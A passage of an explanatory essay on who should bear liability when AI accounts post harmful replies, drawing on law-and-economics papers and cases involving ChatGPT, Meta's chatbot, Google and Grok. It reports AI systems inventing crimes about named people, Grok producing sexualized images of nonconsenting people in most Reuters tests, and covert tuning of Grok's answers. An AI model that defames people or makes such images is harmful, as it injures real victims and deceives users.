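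Holding the requester responsible can deter people from ordering the account to repeat a lie, but it doesn't stop the account from inventing a fine, because the resident had no way to prevent that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one from liability gives that party a reason to do too little.

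When the requester and the operator share the blame, the result depends on how the law divides the damages. If a jury puts 30% of the fault on the operator, s is 0.3 under several liability, and the company in the example is indifferent between doing nothing and checking facts. Under joint and several liability, s is 1 if the requester has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, favors letting victims collect in full from any careless operator or user, because jurors may shift blame to users who can't pay. It concedes that this would burden small AI companies.

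A platform that had to pay for harm caused by another company's account could charge that company, demand better safeguards or ban the account. It can't retrain the model, so its own options are crude. If one company owns both the platform and the account, it hardly matters whether that company is liable as the platform or as the account's owner.

If a court treated the chatbot as a separate speaker and protected the company, nobody would be left to pay damages. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* calls this a possible "liability void." The company might still build safeguards to protect its reputation, but it would have less reason to prevent mistakes that only the victim notices.

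### When one company builds the model and another runs the account

An operator that licenses its model depends on safety work that only the developer can do. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) formally models one developer supplying a language model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, and both they and the developer can invest in safety, for instance by collecting more training data. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefits of its safety work.

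In an extension of the analysis, Tsoy finds that making the developer liable leads to much the same outcome, which is plausible if companies adjust their fees according to who bears the risk. A legal minimum safety standard does raise investment, but a strict one lowers profits and might slow the use of AI or lead the developer to leave the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows that, in theory, a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. This can happen when the law imposes a low minimum only on the company that adapts the model, because the developer can do less, knowing that the other company must make up some of the difference. The effect disappears once the minimum is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached without it. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes it to the earlier paper's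 simpler assumptions about costs and competition, so it is a possibility to watch for rather than a prediction.

Raising liability can also change behavior in one direction and then reverse it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who use a tool that is less accurate for some patients. As their liability rises, they go from using it too much on those patients to using it too little. At still higher levels, the manufacturer finds it worthwhile to make the tool equally accurate for everyone, and the doctors overuse it again. The invented figures for the AI account show a similar reversal. The total cost to society falls from 2.0 to 1.3 as s rises from 0.2 to 0.5, then climbs to 2.6 when s reaches 1.0.

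None of these papers measures how real companies respond to liability, and none is about an account that posts in public.

### Strict liability, negligence and notice

So far, the company in the example has paid the same share of every harm, however careful it was. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm, so it refuses all questions about named people. Victims get full compensation for the little harm that remains, but users lose a useful service.

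A **negligence** rule can do better. Suppose courts require an operator to use good fact-checking but no more. If it complies, it pays 0.3 for the fact-checking and owes nothing for the remaining harm of 1.0. Doing nothing would cost it 2.0, and refusing all those questions would cost 0.9, so it chooses fact-checking. But victims bear the remaining harm. If the false sentence about the fine got past a good fact-checker, the food bank would recover nothing.

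The result also depends on judges choosing the right standard. If they accepted a warning as sufficient care, the company would add one and do nothing more. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, expect that some companies would spend their money on boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy. If judges treated every answer about a named person as careless, the company would refuse to give any, as it would under strict liability.

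**Liability after notice** makes a company pay only for harm that occurs after someone has complained. Suppose a quarter of the harm in the example happens after complaints. The company could hire staff for 0.1 to remove the offending replies quickly, and would then owe nothing. Adding fact-checking would cost 0.3 and save the company nothing. The total cost to society would be 1.6, which is lower than if the company did nothing but higher than with fact-checking alone. Removing a reply does not help a donor who has already read about the fine and stopped giving.

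A rule that depends on what the company knows also gives the company a reason not to look for errors. A company that tests its account for false accusations can use the results to improve it, but a plaintiff can also get them in discovery and use them to argue that the company knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues see the same problem in human feedback, in which people correct a model's answers during training, as is common. The corrections make falsehoods less likely, but they also suggest that someone at the company was aware of them. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating a company that deliberately avoids finding out as if it knew.

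Under negligence, testing counts as care, but the results can count against a company that finds a danger and does little about it. Strict liability has less of this problem, because the company pays whether or not it knew about the danger, and testing helps it pay less.

Section 230 also affects what companies build. A company has the best claim to protection if its system only copies other people's sentences, even harmful ones. Henderson and colleagues warn that the company may lose that protection if its model rewrites such material to make it less harmful. They note that this is close to the problem Congress passed Section 230 to solve. Copying also carries legal risk, because a company may find it harder to defend against copyright claims if its system relies heavily on particular texts.

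They propose to drop the state-of-mind requirement for libel by AI and instead protect a company from liability if it used standard practices for reducing false statements. One such practice could be taking down persistent errors after a complaint. They think this suits chatbots poorly, since a chatbot writes each answer anew, but say it might make sense for output that stays posted on a site. A public reply is output of that kind. They also worry that people would use false complaints to suppress the truth, as some do with copyright takedown notices.

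This proposal would face the same First Amendment obstacle as Ayres and Balkin's when the victim is a public figure. It also leaves open what the standard practices should measure. If an auditor counted only false accusations, an account that never discussed anybody would be the safest. If the auditor also counted reasonable questions that the account refused, the company would have to give some weight to users' loss, which its own calculation leaves out.

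### Blocking a name

In 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had been in prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and that April the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes a filter that ended the conversation whenever certain names came up, including Hood's and those of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

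The filter is about the cheapest way for a company to refuse, and it prevents nearly every false statement that uses the name. But it makes the tool less useful to users, including people who share a name with someone on the list. For a time ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer," which OpenAI called a glitch. A teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used it then to sort a class list. Someone also showed that putting the name on an image in barely legible letters could stop another person's chat.

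The threat of a lawsuit explains Hood's block well, but not all the others. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. He publicized the error but said he had never sued and OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters did sue, but ChatGPT could still write his name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests OpenAI wanted to avoid nuisance threats. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Deccan Herald said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Privacy rules may therefore have played a part, and so may bad publicity in Turley's case.

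The filter didn't affect the versions of the model that OpenAI offers to software developers. OpenAI protected its own product and left other operators to protect theirs, much as one would expect if it thought each operator would be responsible for its own service.

Google may have taken a similar approach with Wolf River Electric, the solar company that lost customers over an invented lawsuit. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, tried to reproduce the search results described in the company's complaint, could not, and concluded that Google had apparently switched off its AI Overview for those searches. Wolf River had already sued, so legal pressure is the most likely reason, though one person's searches are weak evidence that Google switched the feature off.

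A correction is better than a block, and the Campact case may be an example of a correction. After the Hamburg court's order, heise online got replies from Grok that Campact was not tax-funded and that Grok adjusted its answers to comply with the law. Like Grok's apologies, the second statement is not evidence of what xAI did, and the journalists had no earlier test of the same question for comparison.

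### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI stopped the @grok account's replies on the evening of July 8, 2025. People could still talk to the chatbot in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company later said that it had removed the outdated code and "refactored the entire system," as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and it published the new instructions.

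Publicity was probably the main pressure behind this response, which came within a day. Private lawsuits can't explain it, because in the United States an insult against a large group is rarely libel of any one member, so few people could have sued. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the country's president, but only the next day, after the account had gone quiet.

Publicity can make a company remove something without giving it much guidance about what to build instead. The Decoder reports that xAI's revised instructions told Grok not to simply echo consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values," and to always assume that the media and posts on X are biased. xAI was right to remove the instruction to match the tone of a thread, because it had led the account to copy hate speech. But an account that always assumes the media are biased may dismiss a correct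 newspaper report about the food bank's finances and so become less accurate.

Those instructions may have reflected the owner's views more than outside pressure. According to PolitiFact, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. In February 2025, users had also discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's responses to keep it from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Nobody has an obvious legal claim over an answer that leaves out a name, so s is close to 0 for this kind of political tuning, and liability does little to discourage it.

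### The image limits of January 2026

When X's safety team blamed the requesters on January 3, 2026, it threatened to suspend them but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). This fits the calculation, which predicts that a company will punish users and leave the feature alone if it expects requesters to bear the responsibility.

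Eleven days later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also blocked all users from generating such images through Grok on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation and California's attorney general had announced another. Ashley St. Clair sued the day after X's announcement, and the plaintiff in *Doe v. xAI* sued a week later. Private lawsuits therefore came too late to be the direct cause, although the company's lawyers may have expected them. The effect of regulators is harder to separate from that of publicity, because officials were reacting to the same news reports. But the block that applied only where such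 images are illegal is good evidence that the law mattered, since people elsewhere were outraged too.

Reuters then tested how far the limits went. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and asked Grok to make the images sexualized or humiliating. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person. In late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether the drop was due to a change at the company or to chance.

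The public account, however, was no longer producing a flood of such pictures. xAI had responded first to the visible part of the problem, putting its strictest limits where everyone could see the results. One can defend this, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph usually does more harm than one that a single user sees. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another test, in which a reporter got Grok to undress pictures of himself for free in the app, in the private chat on X and on the website, which didn't ask him to open an account.

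Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. Their developers face much the same American law as xAI, so a difference in s can't easily explain the difference in behavior. A better explanation may be that xAI had more to lose by refusing, since it had advertised a "spicy" mode. The cost of a safeguard includes lost business, which varies with what the company has chosen to sell.

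### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck sued Meta before he sued Google, and the Meta dispute shows how a company responded to a complaint and then to a lawsuit. On August 5, 2024, he saw a screenshot on X in which Meta's chatbot linked him to the January 6 riot at the Capitol. He complained to Meta's executives that day, and his lawyer sent a formal demand. According to Browning's summary of the legal complaint, Meta's lawyers said on August 23 that the company had taken action and considered the matter closed. That December, the chatbot still generated claims that photographs showed him at the riot, and by April 2025 it also generated claims that he had pleaded guilty to a crime.

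Starbuck sued on April 29, 2025, and announced it in a video. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized almost immediately and admitted that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem." The suit got more attention than the private complaint had. No one can say how much of that attention was due to the legal claim and how much to the video, which Kaplan said he had watched.

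Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on how to reduce political bias and made-up statements in its AI. In a joint statement carried by KION, the two sides, neither of them a neutral judge, said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy and reducing bias.

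Politics probably influenced the terms. Meta had already said in an April blog post that it was working to remove political bias from its models, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*. The settlement also followed President Trump's executive order against "woke" AI, according to *Meta makes conservative activist an AI bias advisor following lawsuit*. So Meta had a political reason to settle as well as a legal one, though ordinary regulation played little part.

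The remedy also only partly fits the complaint. Starbuck had complained mainly about invented crimes and associations, and a politically balanced model can still invent a crime. Giving one plaintiff a role in tuning the model may make it more careful about people like him than about people who can't afford to sue. A general check on accusations of crime would have served the food bank better.

### Moving the answers into private chats

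If public replies create the greatest legal risk, an operator can stop posting them and answer the requester in private. For example, the account could send the resident a draft about the food bank's funders and let the resident decide whether to post it. The resident would then read the draft before the public does, and might question its claim that the state had fined the food bank.

The operator would benefit even if the resident checked nothing, because its s would fall once the resident chose to publish the sentence. The food bank might be no better off, since the same false sentence could still appear in the thread under a neighbor's name.

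Private answers are also harder for outsiders to correct. Anyone who reads a public reply can object to it, and researchers can collect thousands of replies and measure how often they are wrong. In a private chat, the food bank might never learn why a donor stopped giving. The trade-off is different for sexualized pictures, because publication is a large part of the harm and nobody needs a public record of them. But the Reuters test shows that a company may stop posting the pictures publicly and still make them in private.

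### Insurance, and operators who cannot pay

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which normally covers libel as part of "personal and advertising injury." Since January 2026, insurers have had a standard form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), that removes this cover for anything arising out of generative AI. A broader form also excludes bodily injury and property damage. Both forms are optional for insurers, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude more AI risks.

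The exclusions probably matter less to xAI than to a clinic or shop that runs an AI account, because standard policies already exclude most libel claims against companies in the business of publishing or providing content online. The clinic must now pay for its account's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to be careful. But if it can't pay, the victim has no insurer to collect from.

Insurers can also make companies safer by charging less to those that test their systems or by refusing to cover reckless ones. They have a reason to do so only if someone could be liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that the scope of liability limits how much insurers can do in a regulator's place. If the law held nobody responsible for a public reply, insurers would have no liability to cover.

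A small operator may not care about liability at all. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) discusses this problem for young companies that offer legal advice by AI, and cites Shavell's point that people ignore any liability beyond what they own. Suppose an account a tenth the size of the one in the example does $200,000 of harm a month, and fact-checking would cost its operator $30,000. If the operator owns only $20,000, losing everything in a lawsuit is cheaper than fact-checking, even under strict liability.

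Open-weight models make such operators more likely, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and connect it to a social media account. A victim may then sue the developer, as the Tennessee teenagers did when they added Stability AI to their case. But a developer can't recall or update copies that other people already have. If courts made it pay for every misuse, it might stop releasing its models, and careful users would lose them too.

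The platform is in a better position to act, because every public reply passes through it. X could require the operator of an automated account to identify itself and carry insurance before the account may reply to strangers, though the insurance might be hard to find for now.
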